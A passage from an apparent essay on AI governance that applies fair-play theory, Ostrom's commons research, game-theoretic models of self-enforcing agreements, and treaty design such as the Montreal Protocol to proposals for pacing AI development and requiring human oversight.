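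Nozick based his best-known objection on this difference. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and each give up one day to run it, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. Nozick thinks you may still refuse when your day comes. You might prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts, in which case the scheme leaves you worse off. Even if you gain, he doubts that others can put you in their debt by giving you something you didn't ask for. He compares them to people who throw books into your house and then demand payment.

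A. John Simmons, another American philosopher, replied in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that the neighbour in this story has only received a benefit, while fair play binds people who accept one. When a benefit is hard to avoid, Simmons counts people as accepting it only if they take it willingly, know that it comes from others' cooperation and think it worth the burden it brings. This saves the principle by applying it to fewer people. Under Simmons's test, Hazel has probably not accepted the lower risk of disaster, since it gets that benefit whatever it does. But it can choose whether to court the customers that its slower rivals can no longer serve. If it does so knowing why they are available, and believes the arrangement is worth joining, the charge of unfairness is much stronger.

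Awkwardly, the test also implies that a company owes the others nothing if its directors sincerely believe that AI poses no danger, however mistaken they are. Directors who believe this will not value the others' restraint.

George Klosko argued in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that whether people have accepted a benefit does not matter when the benefit is important enough. He had in mind goods such as national defence and public order, which almost everyone needs for an acceptable life. People who receive such a good owe their share if it is worth what they have to contribute and the scheme divides its burdens fairly. In Klosko's view, Nozick's example seems convincing because broadcasts and books are trivial.

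Protection from a catastrophe would meet Klosko's standard of importance, but a better public image for the AI industry would not. If Hazel can expect 95 under the rule, the benefit is also worth the burden. If the rule freezes Hazel in last place and leaves it with 66.5, the benefit is not worth the burden, and Hazel has a fair complaint. The other companies could address the complaint by letting Hazel develop freely until its systems reached an agreed level of capability. The fairness of a pacing rule thus depends on the size of the danger and how the rule treats companies that are behind, and Hazel's rivals are poor judges of both.

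Fair play also leaves open who may enforce the obligation. Hazel might be acting wrongly without giving four competitors the right to fine it, and competition law limits what companies may agree among themselves. A legislature has a better claim to legitimacy, which is the moral standing, and not just the power, to make and enforce a rule. Rawls came to think that most citizens have a "natural duty" to support just institutions, whether or not they have consented or accepted any benefits. If that is right, Hazel must obey a pacing rule passed by a reasonably just legislature, as it must obey tax and safety laws it never asked for. Simmons denies any such general duty to obey, and someone who agrees with him will need a more direct reason to hold Hazel to the rule, such as the danger Hazel creates for others.

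### Who counts as affected

Hardin asked for agreement from a majority of "the people affected", and a race to automate affects different groups in different ways. Competing companies may lose money or go out of business. Workers may lose their jobs, or keep them but have less say in how they do the work. Users get cheaper and faster services, along with mistakes that nobody has checked for. People in other countries may live with systems their own governments have no power to inspect. Later generations may inherit institutions nobody knows how to run without AI.

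The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. An old version is the Roman legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The principle explains why Alder and Birch should not decide between themselves what happens to human review while their patients bear the consequences.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision, if applied consistently, gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who may vote. Suppose Americans are choosing whether to require human review of insurance decisions made by AI. A software company in India will lose business if the requirement passes but will be unaffected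 if it fails, so officials cannot tell whether the company is affected until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect must have a vote. He applied the same reasoning to setting the agenda, since the choice of what to vote on also affects people.

Goodin took this as an argument for something like world government. He suggested that if that is out of reach, countries might at least owe compensation to outsiders whom their decisions harm. Others have taken the same result as a reason to give up the principle. In Nozick's example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Alder is like the losing suitors, because it suffers when Birch cuts its premiums but has no right to vote on what Birch charges. Being affected matters more when the effect is a harm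 that people have a claim to avoid, such as the wrongful loss of treatment.

Under a narrower principle, only those who have to obey get a vote. This avoids Goodin's regress, but it gives strange results when applied to a single rule. Only five companies would vote on the pacing rule, and only factory owners would vote on a law against pollution. The principle makes more sense when applied to a whole system of law. Everyone who lives under a country's laws helps to choose the legislature, which may then bind companies along with everyone else. Hazel's directors are then outvoted citizens, like people who dislike a speed limit.

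This answer still leaves out two of the groups. Foreigners do not vote in the countries where most of the leading AI companies work, though a disaster could harm them as easily as anyone, and people not yet born cannot vote anywhere. A government can appoint someone to speak for future generations, as Wales did with its Future Generations Commissioner, but nobody can ask those generations whether the commissioner has understood them. Hardin's idea of agreement cannot apply to either group, so a rule has to be defended on the grounds that it protects them from harm.

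A majority in one country might vote for a race whose dangers fall largely on people who have no vote. It might also vote for a pause that delays medicines that people in poorer countries, or people born later, would have wanted.

### Hardin's own proposal

Hardin wrote his formula to defend limits on births. He said that coercion need not mean the arbitrary decisions of distant and irresponsible officials, but it mostly did in India and China, whose governments soon used force to limit births.

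In June 1975, Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in India, jailed opposition leaders, censored the press and later postponed the elections. Her son Sanjay, who held no elected office, promoted a campaign of mass sterilisation. Officials gave schoolteachers and other public employees quotas of people to bring in, and made wages, housing and licences depend on a sterilisation certificate. Police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors carried out more than eight million sterilisations in the year to March 1977. The Shah Commission, a later official inquiry, recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the campaign. The poor suffered most. In March 1977, Indians voted the government out, and Gandhi's party lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar.

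China's leaders introduced the one-child policy around 1980 and kept it until the end of 2015 without ever putting it to a free public vote. Local officials fined parents who had unauthorised children and, in many places, forced women to have abortions. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations.

Neither policy met Hardin's condition. No majority had agreed to them, and they were hardly mutual, since the officials who gave the orders in India seldom bore the burden themselves. But meeting the condition might have made less difference than he hoped. In 1976 the elected legislature of the Indian state of Maharashtra passed a bill to make sterilisation compulsory for couples with three children. The bill never became law. Even if it had, and most people in the state had supported it in a free referendum, a man whom the police held down for the operation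 would have suffered the same wrong.

The coercion may also have been unnecessary. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen compared China with the Indian state of Kerala, where girls were unusually likely to go to school. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from about 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala, without compulsion, and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. China's rate had already dropped by about half during the 1970s, before the one-child policy, though the campaign of those years was not always voluntary.

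Hardin assumed that appeals and private choice would fail, which corresponds to the second premise of the argument about AI. A majority that shared his mistake would have agreed to a cruel policy to solve a problem that people were already solving without it.

### What a majority may not do

If votes cannot justify forced sterilisation, some rights must limit what a majority may agree to. Most lists of such rights include control over one's own body, freedom of conscience and speech, and a fair trial. Hazel's directors might try to add the freedom to run their business with as few people as they like.

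The US Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week because the law interfered with the freedom of bakers and their employers to make contracts. It might have struck down Mill's nine-hour day for the same reason. The Court abandoned this approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women.

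Rawls's list of basic liberties leaves out laissez-faire freedom of contract and the private ownership of factories and other means of production. Mill, a strong defender of individual liberty, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that trade is a social act, because whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He supported free trade because he thought it usually works best. On either view, a legislature may require human review or slower automation if it has good evidence that the rule will help.

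Libertarians disagree, and not only on behalf of the rich. John Tomasi argues in *Free Market Fairness* (2012) that starting and running a business is central to many people's lives and deserves protection much like that given to speech or religion. His argument is a good reason to be careful with a rule that would stop someone from opening a small software firm. It carries less weight for a company with thousands of shareholders, which isn't any one person's life project, especially when the rule only requires the company to check its systems' decisions.

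Some people who work for such a company do have stronger claims. A law that stopped researchers from publishing their ideas, or students from studying how AI works, would restrict inquiry and speech. A pacing rule that covered only the largest training runs would restrict both much less.

Rights can also limit the race to automate. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. A patient with such a right can insist on a human decision even if most policyholders would prefer lower premiums. The majority cannot give up that right for him, just as it cannot approve forced sterilisation.

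A majority that may bind a company still has to choose how to do so. A fine or the loss of a licence takes away money or business, and Hazel can challenge either before an independent judge. If Hazel spent heavily on a product that was legal at the time, it has some claim to a grace period or compensation. That claim is weaker if Hazel began the work after the danger was well known, hoping that no rule would come.

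### What American voters have agreed to

There is strong public support in the United States for slowing AI down. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

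Many of the same people probably also want things that are hard to combine with a slower pace. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about half the adults in that survey gave high priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In a survey about a week earlier, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), most Americans wanted to slow AI development but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These wishes are consistent if China slows down too, or if the United States leads by enough to slow down and stay ahead. No American law can guarantee either condition, so people who gave both answers may support a rule that binds both countries but oppose one that binds only the United States.

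Voters also disagree about who should make the rules. Fox News, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. But they were divided over who should oversee AI, and 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent of adults said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Someone who wants human control of AI can still reasonably refuse to give more power to the people who would be in charge of it.

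Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, cite an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but it is unclear what form any action would take.

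Candidates stand for many policies, so a vote for one is weak evidence of support for any single policy. The same is true of India in 1977, when voters were also judging the arrests and the censorship. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people oppose partly for reasons unrelated to human oversight. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that large majorities opposed having a data centre built in their own community, partly because of worries about the environment and local resources. It also linked opposition to a low opinion of AI in general.

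The clearest agreement came in local and state ballots, where voters approved actual rules. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. But these measures govern where companies may build, and a company can often build elsewhere.

Members of Congress have proposed very different rules. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of advanced AI and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. Someone who told a pollster that AI was moving too fast might support all of these bills or none of them.

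Even voters with clear opinions about each bill might not produce a clear majority. Suppose a third of them want a pause most, then audits, then no rule. Another third want audits most, then no rule, then a pause. The last third want no rule most, but prefer a short pause to permanent audits. Two thirds of the voters then prefer a pause to audits, two thirds prefer audits to no rule, and two thirds prefer no rule to a pause. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome and truthfully claim majority support for it.

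The American constitution also requires more than a majority when the president objects, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. If every member voted, a united Democratic party would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives to pass a rule that President Trump had vetoed. Buchanan and Tullock would recognise the trade-off, in which opponents of a rule are better protected against a narrow majority but everyone risks waiting longer for a decision.

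Most people who answer these polls would not have to obey the rules they favour. When the public votes to slow down five companies, it is coercing others. It may have every right to do so, but the coercion is mutual only if the public also bears a burden. Users would bear one if AI became more expensive or improved more slowly. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and 50 per cent called it good for them personally. At least 7 per cent must have given both answers. They are somewhat like Hardin's herdsmen, who each gain from an animal that helps to ruin the pasture. To find out whether they would agree to mutual coercion, a pollster would have to describe a rule and the burden it would place on them, and ask whether they would accept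 it if everyone else had to.

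## Rules enforced by the parties themselves

The argument's fifth premise is that someone can detect breaches of a rule and make the offender lose more than it gains. Hobbes thought this required a ruler above all the parties. States have no such ruler, and rival companies may not trust one. They could instead try a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps out of its own interest. Whether such an agreement lasts depends on what the parties can do to a member who cheats, and on whether they would do it.

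### The threat of going back to the race

The simplest penalty is to end the agreement. Suppose companies face the same rivals round after round and agree to hold back as long as everyone else does. If one of them breaks the agreement, they all race from the next round on. Four quantities decide whether a company should keep its word:

- *T* (temptation) is what it gets in a round by breaking ranks while the others hold back.
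- *R* (reward) is what it gets in a round when all hold back.
- *P* (punishment) is what it gets in a round when all race.
- δ, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to it now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

Keeping the agreement brings *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* ever after, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

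δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the ten-firm example, *T* is 0.336, *R* is 0 and *P* is −0.24, so δ must be at least 0.336/0.576, or about 0.58. If a round lasts a year and a firm discounts next year's profits by 10 per cent, its δ is 0.9 and it should keep the agreement. If it also has only an even chance of surviving the year, its δ falls to 0.45 and it would gain more by cheating.

Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If the others take *d* rounds to notice, a firm will keep its word only if δᵈ is at least 0.58. A firm with a δ of 0.9 will keep its word as long as its rivals would notice cheating within five years.

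Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every firm expects the others to race forever, no firm gains by holding back alone, no matter how patient it is.

The threat may also be hard to believe. When one firm cheats, each of the other nine loses only 0.064 per round, but if they carry out their threat, each loses 0.24. They would do better to overlook the offence, and a firm that knows this may expect them to. Even with three cheats, the remaining seven lose 0.192 each, still less than they would lose by punishing. Racing to punish one firm also hurts the others, whereas a fine would fall on the cheat alone.

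### When one side can win for good

A company that expects a permanent victory has less reason to fear retaliation. Suppose that a firm that cheats has a probability *w* of putting itself beyond its rivals' reach, so that it goes on earning *T* in every later round. The condition then becomes

δ(1 − *w*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With a δ of 0.9, the ten firms can keep their agreement only if *w* is at most 35 per cent. If winning is worth ten times as much, or 3.36 per round, the limit falls below 6 per cent. More patience hardly raises this limit, which stays below 7 per cent even with a δ close to 1, because a more patient firm also cares more about a permanent prize.

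A decisive lead in AI could tempt a company to break the agreement, as a kingdom tempts Hobbes's Foole, though the lead is worth less if the winner might lose control of its AI. The parties can also reduce the temptation by dividing one large promise into many small ones, as Schelling recommended in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If companies agreed to limits on each stage of development, a company that cheated would gain only one stage's lead before the others could respond. This works only if no single stage gives a decisive lead.

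### Törbel and Bodrum

Ostrom, who had objected to Hardin's account of the commons, collected cases of people governing a shared resource themselves. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. Families there own their fields but share the summer pasture on the mountain. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send up more cows than he can feed through the winter. Neighbours can easily check this, and nobody can evade it by buying cattle in the spring. A local official could fine offenders and keep half of the fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. The villagers voted on their own rules, and an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture.

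Törbel's farmers have kept a shared pasture like the one Hardin described in use for centuries. Ostrom also studied failures, including the fishery at Bodrum in Turkey, where fishermen had once made a good living from small inshore boats. The government encouraged some of them to build larger trawlers, whose early profits attracted more boats. Officials did not enforce a rule requiring trawlers to stay away from the coast, and a local cooperative could not settle the quarrels between trawler crews and small-boat fishermen. Catches eventually became too small to cover many fishermen's costs. Bodrum resembles the AI industry more than Törbel does, because new competitors keep arriving, some have much more capital than others, and governments want them to grow.

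Hardin conceded part of Ostrom's point. In *Science* in 1998, he wrote that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". He had meant a commons with no rules for its use. He and Ostrom agree more than their reputations suggest, because a fine that Törbel's villagers voted to impose on themselves is mutual coercion in Hardin's sense.

### Covenants in the laboratory

Hobbes said that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim on students who played for money in groups of eight. In each round, a player divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and a common fund. The fund paid 23 − *X*/4 per token, where *X* was the total tokens the group put in, so each token lowered the return on everyone else's.

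The group earns most when *X* is 36. If all eight players think only of themselves, they put in 64, and the extra income that the fund can provide falls to 40 per cent of its maximum. The researchers then varied whether players could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another. With 25 tokens each, the groups achieved these shares of the maximum:

| What the players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
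|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, after the group rejected fines | 56% | 56% |

Discussion helped the players much more than Hobbes would have predicted. A single discussion more than doubled their earnings from the fund, even though they could not hold one another to what they agreed. Without discussion, the power to fine left players worse off, because they spent so much on punishing one another, sometimes in revenge for earlier fines. Groups that discussed a plan and chose their own penalties did best, and they rarely needed to use the penalties.

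The comparison between groups that chose fines and groups that rejected them is weaker evidence than the rest, because the groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The players were also students with small sums at stake, and none of them could win so much in one round that the game ended. When players had only 10 tokens each, and so could do less damage by cheating, repeated talk alone brought groups close to the maximum. Companies developing advanced AI would be at the opposite extreme, since a single breach may do great harm.

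### Ostrom's principles among AI developers

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting institutions shared and the failed ones mostly lacked. Here they are, with the state of each in late 2026 for an agreement among AI developers:

1. *Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.* Partly met. Few companies can afford the thousands of specialised chips that the most capable systems require. But the line moves. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year.
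2. *The rules suit local conditions, and burdens match benefits.* Not met. Törbel's farmers could measure what the land would bear by the hay in their barns. AI developers have no agreed measure of how much capability their safety work can support.
3. *Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.* Not met. The companies could give themselves votes, but workers, patients and foreign competitors would have none.
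4. *Those who monitor are users themselves or answer to the users.* Not met. A farmer can count his neighbour's cows from the path, but a company cannot watch a rival train a new system.
5. *Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.* Not met. The companies' main penalty is to resume the race, which is severe and hurts everyone.
6. *Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.* Not met. The companies share no tribunal that could decide whether a new system breaks a limit.
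7. *Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.* Doubtful. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree, and American and Chinese companies answer to governments that distrust each other.
8. *In large systems, local rules fit inside wider ones.* Barely met. Companies have internal policies and some countries have laws, but no international rule on the pace of AI development connects them.

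This is a poor score, though people could build most of the missing features. Ostrom did not claim that an institution needs all of them to survive. Her later handbook chapter, Ostrom (2002), lists group size and differences among members as theoretical puzzles, not as settled obstacles. The small number of AI developers is an advantage.

The resource itself is a greater difficulty. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* defines a common-pool resource as one where each person's use leaves less for the others. A pasture is one example, and farmers who allow too many cows one summer can allow fewer the next. The villages Ostrom studied had centuries to correct their mistakes. If one company's haste can cause an irreversible disaster, an agreement has to work before its members have had much practice.

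### Barrett's treaties

A treaty between states must give each government a reason to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the conditions for this in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003): no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members are willing to carry out their threats.

Suppose ten countries have the ten firms' payoffs and seven of them sign a treaty to hold back. Each member loses 0.192 because the other three race. If one member left, four countries would be racing, and each of the remaining six would lose 0.256 by holding back but only 0.24 if they all abandoned the treaty, so they would abandon it. The country that left would then lose 0.24 instead of 0.192, so it should stay. Such a group looked unstable among the firms because a member would gain by leaving if the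 other six kept holding back.

An eighth country has no reason to join, since it gains 0.208 outside and would lose 0.128 inside. The treaty therefore has seven members, and the ten countries get 70 per cent of the benefit of full cooperation.

Barrett concluded that treaties enforced by their own parties tend to achieve least when there is most to gain. If racing saved a country 0.2 instead of 0.4, a general race would cost each of the ten countries 0.44. Four countries would then be enough to make restraint worthwhile for one another. A fifth would stay out, knowing that the four would carry on without it, so the treaty would secure only 40 per cent of the possible benefit. Governments may sign such treaties in large numbers, but often only because the treaty asks for little more than they would have done anyway.

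### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was an exception to this pattern. Every member of the United Nations had ratified it by 2009. Barrett attributes much of its success to how it changed the payoffs. Members agreed to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The restrictions also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose part of its market, and lose more as others joined.

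The treaty also took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of bearing the burden almost alone.

The ten countries can illustrate how the two provisions work together. Suppose each country gains 0.08 from trading with each of the others, and members of a treaty refuse to trade with outsiders. A country gains 0.336 by racing instead of holding back, but its membership now also decides whom it can trade with:

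| How many of the other nine have joined | Trade lost by staying out | Trade lost by joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.48 | Stay out |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.24 | Stay out |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.16 | Join |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0 | Join |

Once seven others have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.40 more in trade than one that joins, which outweighs the 0.336. Before that point, each country prefers to wait. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A threshold of eight members provides the assurance, because no country loses anything by ratifying until eight have done so, and the last two then have good reason to follow.

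Barrett stressed that a trade ban has to be credible, since members lose trade too. The Montreal ban was credible partly because the members' own industries wanted it, as it stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than most. The American government estimated that the United States would gain many times what it spent on controls even if it acted alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. No company has a harmless substitute for a more capable AI system, and a government that thinks AI will decide the next war may accept a large loss of trade.

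### Whether pressing outsiders is mutual

A country that joins a treaty only to avoid losing its export markets has agreed to it, much as Hobbes's weaker prince agrees to a disadvantageous peace out of fear. The coercion is not mutual for a country that stays out and loses those markets, because it never agreed to the treaty.

Members can reply that they are only declining to trade, and that nobody has a right to trade with them. Under Nozick's test, whether this reply holds depends on the baseline, which is how the other country would have fared in the normal course of events. Refusing to start selling chips to a country that never had any withholds a benefit, but cutting off a country that has built its industry around them leaves it worse off than the baseline. If the members do this to make the country sign, they are threatening it.

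The Montreal Protocol nevertheless came close to being mutual. Its members accepted the limits they pressed on others, and could exempt a non-member from the trade restrictions if it showed that it was keeping to those limits. Poorer countries that joined had ten extra years to comply. The trade restrictions were thus meant to make outsiders share the burden that members had accepted.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a worse model in this respect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar regime for AI, counts 191 member states, but five of them may keep nuclear weapons that the rest have given up. A treaty that let two countries keep developing advanced AI while denying chips to everyone else would have the same defect. Its drafters could still defend it as protection against a common danger, just as someone might restrain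 Cedar to protect its patients, but they would have to show that the danger was real and that the favoured countries' own systems did not create a similar one.

### Draft treaties on superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

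The draft uses Barrett's kind of incentive. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally be forbidden to sell them to non-members. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join. The threat of losing access would be serious because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, which would make chip restrictions less effective over time.

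They also guard against a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Even members would need the approval of the coalition's Executive Council to sell each other chipmaking equipment, and the Council could also cap total chip production. In the repeated game, these provisions lower *w*, because a country that broke the agreement would need longer to turn its breach into a decisive lead.

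The United States and China would both give up the race, so the rule would be mutual between them. The council would begin with only those two governments as members and could act only when both agreed. Each would rely partly on its own intelligence services to check on the other, and no higher authority would punish a breach. Other countries would get chips and protection by joining, but no seat on the council unless the founders gave them one. Those that refused to join could face sanctions and, if they worked towards superintelligence, measures to disrupt their projects.

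Whether a smaller coalition would be enough depends on how quickly outsiders could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They concede that no government currently has the political will for their agreement, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

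Other drafts rely on similar penalties. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also penalise members who broke the limits, through trade restrictions or chips that switch themselves off. Disabling an offender's chips would penalise only that member, whereas a return to the race would also penalise the others.

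Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such a treaty should end, assuming an agreement between the NATO countries and China in which no member can shut down another's chips. The members' main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected AI to make it self-sufficient would have little reason to protect its reputation.

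Members would also want to be able to leave if an outsider began to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is roughly how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build. A longer wait could leave members bound by the limits while an outsider overtook them. The notice period would not stop a government from cheating in secret, but it would let an honest one leave without surprising the others, who might otherwise start racing at the first rumour of a withdrawal.

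### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials have agreed to a much more modest step, holding talks about AI. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump at the White House, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. The first meeting was due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

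A warning channel between the US and China is close to self-enforcing, because neither government wants the other to mistake a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as relations between the countries allow.

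Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's official news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

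If both governments fear losing control of their weapons, the military pledge may be an assurance game, but neither has explained how the other could verify its compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations in two seconds is involved in the decision, but the other government cannot tell from satellite images whether he thought about it.

A wider limit on AI looked unlikely, since Trump said at the same summit that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). By early December, the status of the dialogue was unclear. In *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Kanchwala (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

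The two countries have one advantage over the ten firms because each can hurt the other without racing. The United States can withhold chips, and China can withhold minerals that American manufacturers need. But they are already using these measures for other purposes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government announced new limits on chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, and that China threatened countermeasures.

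US limits on chip sales to China are coercive but not mutual, since the United States accepts no matching limit on itself. They also remove a penalty that could have enforced a future treaty, because the United States cannot deter China from breaking it by threatening to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. It could still offer to sell them if China accepted limits on AI that the United States accepted too.

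Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American calls for restraint are aimed at China. In his September essay in favour of slowing AI development, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily compared the American companies' plans to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The editorial still welcomed talks between the two governments, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. On the day the editorial appeared, a Chinese standards body published its own warning that AI might develop beyond human control.

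The complaint is fair, and it is consistent with Ostrom's principle that those affected by a rule should help shape it. But the Montreal Protocol's first members also settled its main rules before some of the most important countries had joined. China and India stayed out at first, objecting that richer countries had caused most of the damage and that the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members amended the treaty and created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

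## What a rule on human oversight would require and how it could be enforced

A government can fine an insurer or an AI company within its own borders without a treaty. The argument's fifth premise, that someone can enforce the rule, should therefore be easier to satisfy within a country than between countries. How easy depends on what the rule requires. An inspector can count computer chips or employees, but cannot easily tell whether a physician thought about a patient's file before signing it.

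### Four things a rule could control

A rule could control who makes a decision, how much review an AI system's work gets, how fast companies develop new capabilities, or how much it costs to automate. Each addresses a different race, and a company could meet each in name only:

| What the rule controls | The race it addresses | Compliance in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes a given decision | Companies remove people from decisions about patients, workers or borrowers | A person signs whatever the system recommends |
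| How much review the AI's work gets | Companies cut the time and staff they spend on checking | Reviewers put in the hours but lack the knowledge or authority to disagree |
| How fast capabilities develop | AI companies build stronger systems before they know how to control them | A company delays public releases but keeps developing and using new systems internally |
| How much automation costs | Companies replace workers sooner than they jointly would | A company keeps employees who only approve what the system does |

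A tax on automated tasks would charge Alder for replacing a physician, but Alder could pay the tax and leave the system unchecked. A pacing rule for AI companies would not stop Alder from dismissing its reviewers either, because the systems Alder needs already exist.

A government can change the cost of automation without using a tax. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. A payment of $100 for each job kept gives an employer the same reason to keep a worker as a charge of $100 for each job cut. Companies would accept the payment more easily, but it comes out of public funds and also goes to employers who would have kept their workers anyway. Neither measure ensures that the workers who keep their jobs check what the automated systems do.

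### Reviewers who cannot disagree

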